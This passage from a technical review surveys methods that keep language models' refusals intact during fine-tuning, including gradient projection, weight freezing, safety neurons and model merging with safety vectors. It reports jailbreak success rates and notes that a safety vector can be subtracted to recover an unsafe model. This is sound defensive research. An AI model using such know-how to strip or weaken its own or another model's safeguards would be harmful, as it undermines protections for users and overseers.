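Mistral was safer after fine-tuning than before. A constraint that only preserved its old behaviour could not have caused this improvement. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened the model's other features and thereby strengthened its safety features.

In a separate experiment on commonsense questions, Llama-2-7B-chat with SaLoRA averaged 62.9% accuracy and gave no harmful answers, compared with 59.2% accuracy and 7.8% harmful answers for LoRA. But without its special starting values, SaLoRA was less accurate than LoRA. The projector therefore seems to make learning harder, and the starting values seem to make up for it. The team measured only accuracy when they removed the starting values, so it is unclear how much those values contribute to safety.

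A projector that removes 32 of 4,096 output directions would remove less than 1% of a random update's squared length. If the projector is responsible for most of the safety gain, then either real updates overlap heavily with those directions, or the small part that does overlap causes most of the damage to safety.

The results may also depend on the training setup. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA on their own tasks, where a tenth of the data was harmful. It performed worse than every other defence they tested, and they left it out of their tables.

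### Removing only the conflicting part of a gradient

A projector removes movement along a protected direction whether it would weaken refusals or strengthen them. Gradient methods can be more selective. Write g for the gradient of the task loss and s for the gradient of the safety loss. A small step along −g raises the safety loss whenever g·s is negative, and only then does the trainer need to correct it:

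```
if g·s < 0:    g ← g − (g·s / ‖s‖²) s
```

If s = (0, 1) and g = (3, −2), the correction turns g into (3, 0). If g = (3, 2), the step already makes the model safer, so g stays the same. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this rule and then adds a multiple of s, so that every step also trains the model on safety. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the two gradients conflict in a large fraction of steps. It chooses at random which one to correct, so that the correction doesn't always favor the same goal.

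Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report that safety gradients in aligned models lie in a low-rank subspace, while task gradients spread over many more directions and often oppose the safety gradients. They also find that one example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the components of the task gradient that conflict with the safety subspace.

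The result for a single example is plausible, because refusals of very different requests tend to open with similar words. Making those words more probable may require a similar change to the weights whatever the request. If so, moving the weights in that direction promotes refusal but may do little for other parts of alignment, such as honesty.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues prove that SPF limits the drift in safety while training on the task still converges. The standard argument for this kind of update shows what such guarantees depend on. If the gradient of the safety loss changes by at most β per unit of distance, then a step of size η along a corrected gradient d satisfies:

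```
L_safe(θ − ηd) ≤ L_safe(θ) − η s·d + ½ β η² ‖d‖²
```

The correction ensures that s·d is not negative, so the middle term can't raise the bound. If d is never longer than G, then T steps raise the safety loss by at most ½βη²G²T. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps halves this bound.

The argument assumes that s is the true safety gradient at the current weights. If the estimate is wrong by a vector of length e, each step can increase the safety loss by as much as ηeG, and T steps can increase it by as much as ηTeG. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps does not change this total. An estimate from one example, or one made before training and never updated, could therefore weaken the guarantee considerably.

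The corrected gradient always points partly along the original one, so a small enough step lowers the task loss unless d is zero. Training can therefore stop at a point where the task loss could still fall, but only by raising the safety loss. The trainer wants this when the examples are harmful, but when they are harmless it means the model learns less of the task. How much less depends on how far refusals and ordinary skills share the same directions.

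Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that SPF maintains task performance and recovers nearly all of the model's original safety, even when the training data is harmful. They also report that it withstands long training and jailbreaks that adapt to the model.

### SafeAnchor and repeated fine-tuning

Companies may fine-tune the same model several times, for instance on medical data and later on legal data. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents a method for this case. The method computes the gradients of 500 safety examples with respect to the LoRA weights and uses them to form an empirical Fisher matrix for each layer. It takes the leading eigenvectors that account for 90% of the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, about eight per layer on average, and removes those directions from the task gradient. The projection is weaker in layers with low Fisher values.

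SafeAnchor also uses safety data in three other ways. A KL-divergence penalty discourages changes to the model's answers on the safety examples. After training on each domain, Llama Guard checks the model's answers to 200 harmful prompts, and if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%, the model trains on safety examples for another 200 steps. SafeAnchor then recomputes the sensitive directions and merges them with the old ones.

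Llama-2-7B-chat was fine-tuned on five harmless domains in turn. The safety score is the average of three percentages: refusals of harmful prompts, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
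| Gradient surgery | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor slows the loss to about two points per domain but does not stop it. After three domains, its average task score was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for LoRA.

Projection accounts for most of the benefit. After three domains, strict projection alone had a safety score of 79.6, compared with 52.1 for EWC, while their task scores were similar (58.3 and 59.4). This supports the earlier point that EWC's diagonal matrix misses much of what matters, although a stronger EWC penalty might have narrowed the gap.

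When Guo and colleagues stopped updating the subspace between domains, the full method's score fell from 85.2 to 80.1. This fits Springer and colleagues' argument that a fixed subspace protects a model only while the model's sensitive directions do not change.

Two of the results are hard to explain. Weakening the projection in some layers raised the safety score from 79.6 to 82.4, even though letting more of the task gradient through should, if anything, have lowered it. The other is the high starting score of 91.4. Even with perfect refusals and no bias, a model would need 74% on TruthfulQA to reach that score, and models of Llama-2's size usually do much worse on this test of common misconceptions.

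SafeAnchor defines its directions by the entries of B and A. If B starts at zero, the first subspace therefore leaves A unprotected, as a Fisher penalty on a new adapter would. SafeAnchor also starts a new adapter for each domain. Because the effect of a change to B on W depends on A, directions found with an old adapter may no longer affect refusals in the new one.

### Constraining weights and activations together

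*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* bases its case for restricting both weights and activations on how a single layer's output changes. For a layer with output y = f(Wh), where h is its input, the change after fine-tuning is approximately:

```
Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀ Δh + ΔW h₀)
```

If the trainer limits only the weight update ΔW, the term W₀Δh can still be large, because the old weights W₀ pass on any change Δh in the layer's input. Limiting only Δh on a set of reference prompts still allows ΔW to produce large changes on other prompts.

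The half of the argument about activations is sound, but the half about weights holds in fewer cases than it appears to. For a given prompt, h can change only if fine-tuning has changed the weights of earlier layers. If every trained matrix satisfies ΔW X = 0, then Δh is zero on the prompts in X, so the old weights have no change in activations to propagate. The argument still applies when the constraint is approximate, when a prompt lies outside the span of X, or when some trained matrices are unconstrained.

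All three can happen in the proposed method, coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC). CWAC applies a null-space projector to the gradient of only one matrix per layer, the last one in the feed-forward block, and treats eigenvalues below a threshold as zero. The training algorithm updates any other weights freely.

The activation constraint uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations with a few features from a much larger set. The team trained it on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the features linked to refusal close to their original values on harmful prompts. Like replay, the penalty requires running safety prompts throughout training.

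After fine-tuning on three harmless tasks, the average harmful scores were:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% | 18.9% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 17.6% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 33.7% | 24.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% | 29.5% | 10.1% |

The weight projection alone beat most of the other defences, and the activation penalty alone beat AsFT, but combining them gave the lowest harmful score in every model. This result is better support for using both than the theoretical argument is. *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* learns edits to the activations instead of the weights and keeps those edits orthogonal to an estimated refusal subspace. On three sets of harmful prompts, this gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a lower ASR than standard fine-tuning did.

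I am cautious about CWAC's task scores. In that paper, Llama-2-7B scores 70.8% on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning, about three times the 23.8% that Zhang, Yang and colleagues report for the same model with LoRA. Differences in training could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The learning rate also has a large effect on safety. Raising it to 0.0001 increased CWAC's harmful score from 35% to 68% and AsFT's from 47% to 82%. If every trained matrix satisfied an exact null-space constraint, step size would make no difference for prompts inside the span. The increase must therefore come from prompts outside it, from the small eigenvalues the method treats as zero, or from the weights it leaves free.

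## Freezing the weights that matter most for safety

A trainer can freeze a weight by setting its gradient to zero, so it keeps its aligned value throughout fine-tuning. If refusals depend on a small share of the weights, freezing that share should preserve the refusals and leave the other weights free to change for the user's task.

Refusals seem to depend on a small share of a model's weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that about 3% of the weights in two Llama-2 chat models matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. When these weights were removed, the models lost most of their refusals but kept most of their other abilities.

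Freezing such weights did not save the refusals, however. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a few harmless Alpaca examples and froze a growing share of its weights, starting with those most important for safety. The table gives the ASR afterwards:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
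| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing these weights helped after fine-tuning on ten examples, though perhaps only because fewer weights were being trained. The table doesn't include a comparison with freezing the same number of random weights. After 50 examples, freezing made almost no difference until two-thirds of the weights were frozen, and even then the model answered 85% of harmful prompts.

### Why protecting a necessary part is not enough

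A weight can be necessary for refusals without being sufficient for them. Suppose a layer computes a refusal score from two inputs, and the model refuses when the score is positive. The input h is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, while c is 1 for every request:

```
score = 2h − 1c
```

A harmful request scores 1, so the model refuses it, and a harmless one scores −1. Setting the first weight to zero would lower the harmful request's score to −1, so a removal test correctly shows that this weight is necessary.

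If we freeze the first weight and fine-tune on harmless requests, training pushes the second weight down, because complying lowers the loss on this data. Once the second weight reaches −3, a harmful request scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the model complies. Freezing made no difference because h is 0 throughout the harmless data, so the first weight had a gradient of zero and would have stayed at 2 anyway.

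A removal test changes one part of the network while the rest stays fixed, so it can't show whether that part, if frozen, will keep working when fine-tuning changes the rest.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. They may be right, but a stronger push towards compliance from an existing weight is enough to explain the example. This simpler explanation also fits Cao and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuned models can still recognise harmful requests. The freezing experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

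Copying activations between models comes closer to testing whether particular neurons are sufficient for safety. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that an unaligned model can become safer when a sparse set of its neurons is given activations from an aligned model. Freezing the weights of those neurons would not have the same effect, since their activations also depend on the outputs of earlier layers. The paper also finds that the neurons for safety and helpfulness overlap heavily, in which case freezing one set would restrict the other.

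### SN-Tune trains the safety neurons

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a safety neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix whose removal noticeably changes the model's internal activity on every harmful request in a set. Safety neurons contain less than 1% of the model's weights.

Safety-neuron tuning (SN-Tune) freezes everything except these neurons and trains them on examples of refusals. This extra safety training happens before the user's fine-tuning and needs only one pass through 50 examples. The average ASR over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak fell from 65.5% to 2.0% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 70.8% to 4.5% in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Scores on general tests did not fall.

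The added safety mostly disappeared when the team then fine-tuned on GSM8K in the ordinary way. They therefore tried a variant, RSN-Tune (the R stands for "robust"), which trains only the safety neurons that are not also important for processing Wikipedia text. They reasoned that a user's fine-tuning will mostly change the neurons that handle ordinary text, so refusals stored in other neurons should survive.

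| Model | ASR of the original | GSM8K only | SN-Tune, then GSM8K | RSN-Tune, then GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0% | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36% | 79% | 72% | 41% |

RSN-Tune helped considerably and barely reduced accuracy in mathematics, but the Mistral result is less good than it looks. SN-Tune had already lowered that model's ASR on direct requests from 36% to 0%, so GSM8K training then raised it by 72 points, compared with 43 points in the model without SN-Tune. RSN-Tune probably also started from a low rate, in which case its final 41% is a large loss of safety too.

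Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to a shortage of safety neurons that ordinary text doesn't use. A trainer who looked for safety neurons only in English might also leave other languages poorly protected, because those found with prompts in one language typically overlapped by less than 30% with those found in another.

Kim and colleagues describe SN-Tune as freezing the safety neurons during the user's fine-tuning, which is nearly the reverse of the method Zhao's team originally proposed. Their SN-Tune results may therefore provide little evidence about the original method.

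### Safe Delta edits the finished update

Freezing and SN-Tune both require the trainer to choose the important weights before seeing what fine-tuning does. *Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead edits the update after fine-tuning. It estimates how much the update reduces safety, and keeps the parts that provide the most utility while the total safety loss stays under a limit. It then adds a "safety compensation vector", a further change to the weights meant to offset the remaining loss.

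The selection step keeps the parts of an update that together add the most utility without reducing safety by more than a set limit. For example, an update might have three parts that add 5, 4 and 1 units of utility and reduce safety by 4, 1 and 2 units. If the limit is 5 units of safety, the best choice is to keep the first two parts, for a utility of 9. If the limit is 3, the first part alone exceeds it, so the best choice is to keep the other two, for a utility of 5.

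In a real matrix, the effects of individual entries on safety don't simply add up, which is one reason a correction is useful. If a row of the update is (3, −3) and a harmful prompt produces the input (1, 1), the two entries cancel and the layer's output doesn't change. Deleting the −3 would change the output by 3. A trainer who removes some entries may therefore need to adjust the remaining ones. A related method by Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), IRR (identify, remove and recalibrate), deletes the parts of the update it identifies as unsafe and then recalibrates the rest.

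Editing weights after fine-tuning has an advantage over freezing them. In the refusal-score example, a trainer could see that the second weight had fallen from −1 to −3 and reverse some of the change, even though no removal test had marked that weight as a source of refusals. How well this works depends on how accurately the trainer estimates the loss of safety. Lu and colleagues report that Safe Delta preserved safety on four datasets without reducing the benefit of harmless ones, but Kim and colleagues found that it greatly reduced task accuracy in their own tests.

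### WSR-Tune rotates the weights before freezing them

Kim and colleagues keep the idea of freezing but change what the trainer freezes. Because safety information may be spread over many entries of each matrix, their method, WSR-Tune (for "weight space reparameterization"), first rewrites the matrix in coordinates where the information should be more concentrated. For each weight matrix W:

1. Run safety examples, which are harmful prompts paired with refusals, through the aligned model. Collect the inputs that reach W as the columns of a matrix H.
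2. Decompose their covariance as HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ. The columns of U are orthogonal input directions, ordered by how strongly the safety examples activate them.
3. Rotate the matrix into these coordinates: W̃ = WU. The model itself doesn't change, because W = W̃Uᵀ.
4. Compute the gradient of the safety loss for each coefficient in W̃, and add up its absolute values over the safety examples.
5. Freeze the coefficients with the highest totals, 10% by default, and train the rest on the user's data.

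The refusal score from earlier can serve as the top row of a 2 × 2 matrix. Every harmful request produces the input (1, 1), so the first column of U points along (1, 1):

```
W = | 2  -1 |    U = | 0.71   0.71 |    W̃ = WU = | 0.71   2.12 |
    | 1   3 |        | 0.71  -0.71 |             | 2.83  -1.41 |
```

Suppose that refusals depend only on the top output, and that a unit change in this output changes the safety loss by one unit. The importance scores are then:

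```
ordinary coordinates:  | 1  1 |      after rotation:  | 1.41  0 |
                       | 0  0 |                       | 0     0 |
```

Rotation moves the safety information from two entries into one coefficient. Suppose the trainer may freeze only one number. In ordinary coordinates, the top two entries tie. Freezing the 2 lets the −1 fall to −3, which destroys the refusal, as before. Freezing the −1 protects the refusal but stops the top row from learning anything from harmless requests, whose input is (0, 1).

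After rotation, the trainer freezes the 0.71 and trains the 2.12. If training raises the 2.12 to 4.95, the top row of W becomes (4, −3). Harmless requests now score −3, which is what the user's data rewarded. Harmful requests still score 4 − 3 = 1, because training changed both original weights but not the combination that matters for refusals.

WSR-Tune is closely related to null-space projection. Freezing a whole column of W̃ would prevent any change in the layer's response to the corresponding input direction, whereas WSR-Tune can freeze that direction for some outputs and leave it free for others.

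In a real model the separation is much less clear. Kim and colleagues took 256 safety examples and 256 mathematics problems, all held out when building the coordinates, and measured how much of the activations' squared length lay in frozen directions. In ordinary coordinates, a 10% mask covered 32.1% for safety examples and 28.7% for mathematics. After rotation, it covered 53.0% and 35.9%. Rotation made the mask more selective, but it still restricted more than a third of the activity used for mathematics.

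### How much does the rotation contribute?

In a preliminary test, the team fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B model and averaged its ASR over direct requests and three automated ways of writing jailbreaks (AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP):

| What the team froze | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.84% |
| 10%, ordinary coordinates | 33.95% |
| 30%, ordinary coordinates | 21.44% |
| 50%, ordinary coordinates | 18.43% |
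| 10%, after rotation | 14.67% |

Freezing 10% of the weights after the rotation worked better than freezing half of them without it, which suggests that the rotation is very valuable. However, the team give no task accuracy for this test, and a model that learns less from fine-tuning tends to stay safer.

Their ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat does include accuracy. It gives a different impression:

| Training on GSM8K | Average ASR | Accuracy |
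|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 20.78% | 41.17% |
| Important weights frozen, ordinary coordinates | 9.17% | 40.41% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.90% | 38.99% |

Here an ordinary mask provides 11.6 points of the 13.9-point improvement. Rotation adds the remaining 2.3 points but lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. The rule for choosing weights seems to matter more, because freezing neurons chosen by Wei and colleagues' procedure still left ASR at 15.77%. Differences between the starting models may explain part of the disagreement between the two tests, since the first model was much easier to jailbreak after ordinary fine-tuning.

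Chance could account for much of the 2.3-point difference. The team reordered the outputs of each matrix and flipped some of their signs. This only relabels the coefficients, so WSR-Tune should freeze the same ones and train the others in the same way, apart from rounding. Yet ASR rose from 6.90% to 8.38%, and accuracy from 38.99% to 39.95%. When the team instead used half of the safety examples to score the coefficients, ASR was 9.09%, almost the same as with the ordinary mask. The team used a single random seed throughout, so the size of the rotation's benefit on this model is quite uncertain.

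The share of frozen coefficients also had surprisingly little effect:

| Frozen after rotation | Average ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.82% | 38.82% |
| 10% | 6.90% | 38.99% |
| 30% | 8.07% | 40.41% |
| 50% | 5.06% | 37.76% |

One possible reason is that a few directions account for most of the activity on safety examples, so the top 1% of coefficients already includes the ones that matter. The singular values of the activations fall off quickly, which supports this explanation.

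Another possibility is that the rotation protects refusals without any freezing, because of the optimiser. The team used AdamW, a version of gradient descent that rescales gradients so that every trained number takes steps of roughly similar size. If an important direction is spread evenly over 4,096 entries, all of them can step together in ordinary coordinates, which moves the weights 64 times as far along that direction as a step of the same size in one rotated coefficient. Training in rotated coordinates could therefore slow movement along the main safety directions. The ablation doesn't include the run that would test this, in which the matrices are rotated and nothing is frozen.

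The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat also mainly concern jailbreaks, because even ordinary fine-tuning left its ASR on direct requests at 0%. The whole difference in average ASR therefore comes from the three jailbreak methods. Zhao and colleagues found an ASR of 41% on direct requests after training the same model on the same mathematics problems, which again suggests that these measurements depend heavily on the setup. The benefit of WSR-Tune over ordinary fine-tuning does not depend on keyword scoring, however. When a separate model judged the same answers, ASR was 17.64% for ordinary fine-tuning and 7.44% for WSR-Tune.

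Building the coordinates took about nine and a half minutes on one high-end GPU, compared with 39 minutes for training. Kim and colleagues also made a LoRA version, which rotates A and freezes 30% of the entries in both A and B. It initializes A and B from the main pieces of W, because LoRA's usual starting update of zero would leave no aligned weights in the adapter to protect. The protection is looser than in full fine-tuning because a frozen entry of B multiplies entries of A that can still change. After GSM8K training, this version reduced average ASR from 25.86% to 7.42% and accuracy from 36.16% to 33.45%. It gave no protection after training on news topics, where its ASR was 7.98%, compared with 7.52% for ordinary LoRA.

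## Merging a fine-tuned model with a safer one

Freezing and projection both require the trainer to work out which weights or directions refusals depend on. The simplest kind of model merging doesn't. The user fine-tunes the aligned model in the ordinary way, then takes a weighted average of its weights before and after:

```
θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_aligned + λ θ_tuned
         = θ_aligned + λ Δθ
```

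Setting λ = 0 gives the aligned model, and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. As the second line shows, merging a fine-tuned model with the aligned model it started from multiplies the update by λ, which shrinks it equally in every direction. Linear merging would therefore be a useful baseline for Safe LoRA and CSULoRA.

### Why part of an update can be enough

Merging helps if the model gains most of the task skill early on the line between the two models and loses most of its safety late. There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose that the task loss is lowest at the fine-tuned model, the safety loss is lowest at the aligned model, and both are quadratic along the line. The merged model then has a share 1 − (1 − λ)² of the task improvement and a share λ² of the safety damage:

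| λ | Share of task improvement | Share of safety damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 56% |

The task loss and the safety loss are each nearly flat around their own minimum, so the second half of the fine-tuning update adds only a quarter of the task improvement but causes three-quarters of the damage to safety.

Real losses are not quadratic over long distances. If the safety basin has a flat floor and steep sides, merging would work even better than under a quadratic loss, provided λ is small enough to keep the merged model on the floor. The argument is weaker for contaminated data, because training then teaches the model to answer harmful requests directly, and that behaviour may appear as early along the line as any other skill.

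### Merging a model with its own parent

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested linear merging on three aligned models. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on four harmless tasks, using three random seeds. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and picked the one with the best validation score on the task, without considering safety. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ASR is measured on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, on which the aligned model scored 1.2%. The medical and tool-use scores measure similarity to reference answers, with a maximum of 1.

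| Task | Score: aligned | Fine-tuned | Merged | ASR: fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Medical advice | 0.524 | 0.571 | 0.574 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Code | 71.6% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Tool use | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.927 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

Merging made the model safer on every task without lowering its task score. The benefit was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where merging lowered the attack success rate from 17.9% to 12.3% after reasoning training but raised it from 8.1% to 9.4% after tool-use training. In Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning alone had done little damage to safety.

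The merged Llama model beat the fully fine-tuned one on all four tasks, so fine-tuning had probably moved the weights too far along the line. Farn and colleagues had already noticed that models did better early in training than after three full passes through the data. Stopping even earlier or using a lower learning rate might provide some of the same benefit as merging. They compared merging with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting, but not with either of these.

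They also tried spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. When two sets of weights point in almost the same direction, as a model and its fine-tuned version usually do, the arc and the line nearly coincide. MergeKit, the software they used, even switches to the straight line when the cosine is above 0.9995. The linear and SLERP results for medical advice can therefore probably serve as two points on one line:

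| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, medical advice | Task score | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.524 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Linear merge | 0.574 | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| SLERP merge | 0.579 | 5.8% | 24.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.571 | 30.1% | 38.9% |

If so, the large gap in ASR between the two merges comes mainly from the choice of λ. Their task scores are almost the same, so a user who tunes λ on the task alone could easily end up with the less safe merge. Choosing λ well requires a safety test but no safety training data.

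Farn and colleagues fine-tuned only on harmless data and tested only direct requests, so their results don't cover contaminated data or jailbreaks. In the comparison by Alssum and colleagues described earlier, replay was safer than MagMax, another merging method.

### Why merging works best between relatives

Averaging two arbitrary networks usually destroys both, even if they do the same thing. Suppose that two small networks each compute x₁ − x₂ using two hidden neurons, a and b:

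| | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | x₁ | x₂ | a − b |
| Network 2 | x₂ | x₁ | b − a |
| Average | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 |

Two networks can differ only in the order of their neurons and still average to a network that always outputs zero. Nothing in separate training makes two networks order their neurons the same way. Fine-tuning starts from an existing order and usually changes the weights too little to alter it, so two models fine-tuned from the same model can still have their neurons in the same order.

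Experiments fit this explanation. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, cite several earlier studies in which interpolated networks stayed accurate, especially when the original networks shared part of their training. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) reports that interpolating between an instruction-following model and a related reasoning model produces a continuous path of models. Behavior can change at different rates along such a path. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) found that accuracy and answer length in similar merges changed slowly while the reasoning model's share was low.

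People who merge LoRA adapters from public collections can easily mistake which base model an adapter was made for. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked four adapters offered for version 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and found that two were made for version 0.1 or 0.2. Both had passed a check on the size of their updates.

### RESTA adds a safety vector

Linear merging gives up part of the task update to recover safety. RESTA, a method from Bhardwaj and colleagues, instead keeps the whole update and adds a correction. RESTA is a form of task arithmetic, which treats the weight change from learning a skill as a vector that people can add to other models to give them the skill or subtract to remove it.

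The alignment direction would be the obvious safety vector, but it also reflects instruction tuning. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, which made it unsafe but should have left most of its other abilities intact. They then computed:

```
δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_harmful
θ_RESTA = θ_tuned + γ δ_safe
```

In effect, RESTA subtracts a share γ of a harmful fine-tuning update. The team assume that ordinary fine-tuning adds a useful task shift and a harmful shift of −c δ_safe. RESTA then leaves a safety error of (c − γ) δ_safe, which is zero if γ = c. The method doesn't estimate c, and the team used γ = 0.5 for every model.

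They tested Llama-2-7B-chat after training on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code, and mathematics. GPT-4 judged the answers to four sets of harmful questions. These are average shares of unsafe answers over the five kinds of training:

| Harmful questions | Aligned | LoRA | LoRA + RESTA | Full fine-tuning | Full + RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
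| HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5% | 29.7% | 10.3% | 12.0% | 2.6% |
| DangerousQA | 1.5% | 7.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.7% |

The 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from CatQA, so the other three sets are a fairer test, and RESTA did about as well on them. RESTA lowered the LoRA models' task performance by less than one point on average, and the fully fine-tuned models' by almost nothing. Deleting a random 30% of the fine-tuning update and scaling up the rest (a technique called DARE) before adding the vector usually made LoRA models slightly safer.

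No single γ suits every model. After LoRA fine-tuning and RESTA, the model trained on Hindi gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of CatQA questions, compared with 20.9% for the model trained on code. Raising γ towards 1 brought the safety of the model trained on Chinese instructions close to that of the original Llama-2, with little loss in task performance.

The vector was also partly effective in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, RESTA reduced the LoRA models' rate of unsafe answers from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the aligned model.

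Anyone who has a safety vector can also subtract it. Subtracting δ_safe from the aligned model simply gives back the harmful one.

### SafeMERGE changes only some of the matrices

The method in *SafeMERGE* leaves much of the fine-tuned model alone and merges the rest with a second, safer model. To make the safer model, the team fine-tune the aligned model with LoRA on up to 2,500 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. They need to do this only once for each aligned model. They then take the following steps for each adapted matrix:

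1. Apply Safe LoRA's similarity test, with threshold τ, to the task update ΔW_task.
2. If the update passes, keep it.
3. Otherwise replace it with αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, where ΔW_safe is the update from safety training.

The best τ was between 0.65 and 0.75. At these settings the method merged 28 of 64 matrices in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. The table gives the results after GSM8K training. Llama Guard judged the answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

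| Model | Harmful answers: original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeMERGE | Accuracy: fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 24.9% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% | 28.3% | 11.9% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 25.3% | 18.8% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 60.7% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2% | 22.1% | 18.3% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 56.3% | 78.4% |

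Three of the four models were safer than before fine-tuning. The merged matrices kept 80% of the task update in the Llama models and 70% in Qwen-2. This reduction is mild, so most of the improvement probably comes from the new safety training that SafeMERGE adds. Mixing the same 2,500 safety examples into the mathematics data was nearly as effective. With this method, 7.5% to 13.7% of answers were harmful, and accuracy was at most about a point lower than with SafeMERGE.

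It is less clear that the similarity test picks the right matrices, given the weaknesses it shares with Safe LoRA. The paper doesn't compare it with merging an equal number of randomly chosen matrices, which would be a good control. The closest comparison picks matrices by Euclidean distance, and it cut Llama-3.1's accuracy to 42.1%, far below even the original model's 73.8%. Blending in a modest amount of safety training should not lower accuracy that much, whichever matrices the team chose, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

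RESTA's large accuracy losses here also contrast with the original results. SafeMERGE built its safety vectors from different and probably larger harmful datasets, which may have made the vectors longer and γ = 0.5 too large.

SafeMERGE uses a specially trained safe model partly because released instruct models are not always safe. The paper gives Mistral-7B-Instruct as an example. Merging such a model with its fine-tuned version would mostly restore the original model's weak refusals.

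### LSSF adds only part of the safety vector

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, argue that safety vectors such as RESTA's also contain changes that damage general abilities. They therefore try to extract the part that matters for safety before adding it. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the aligned model on 500 harmful questions and answers, and subtract the result from the aligned model to get δ_safe.
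2. Run 128 harmful questions and safe refusals through the aligned model, and record each weight matrix's outputs.
3. Find the r strongest directions in those outputs, which form the columns of U.
4. Add UUᵀδ_safe to the fine-tuned weights, with extra weight on the strongest directions.

SaLoRA and LSSF find their directions in much the same way, but SaLoRA blocks the task update from changing them, whereas LSSF moves the fine-tuned model along them after training.

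LSSF sets the rank r separately for each matrix. If pᵢ is the share of the outputs' squared length along direction i, that direction contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to a total called the singular value entropy. LSSF keeps just enough directions, largest share first, to exceed a fraction η of this total. Suppose the shares are 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. The first two directions have 90% of the squared length but only 66% of the entropy, so at η = 0.8 LSSF would also keep the third, which brings the entropy to 83%. If the four shares were equal, it would keep all four directions.

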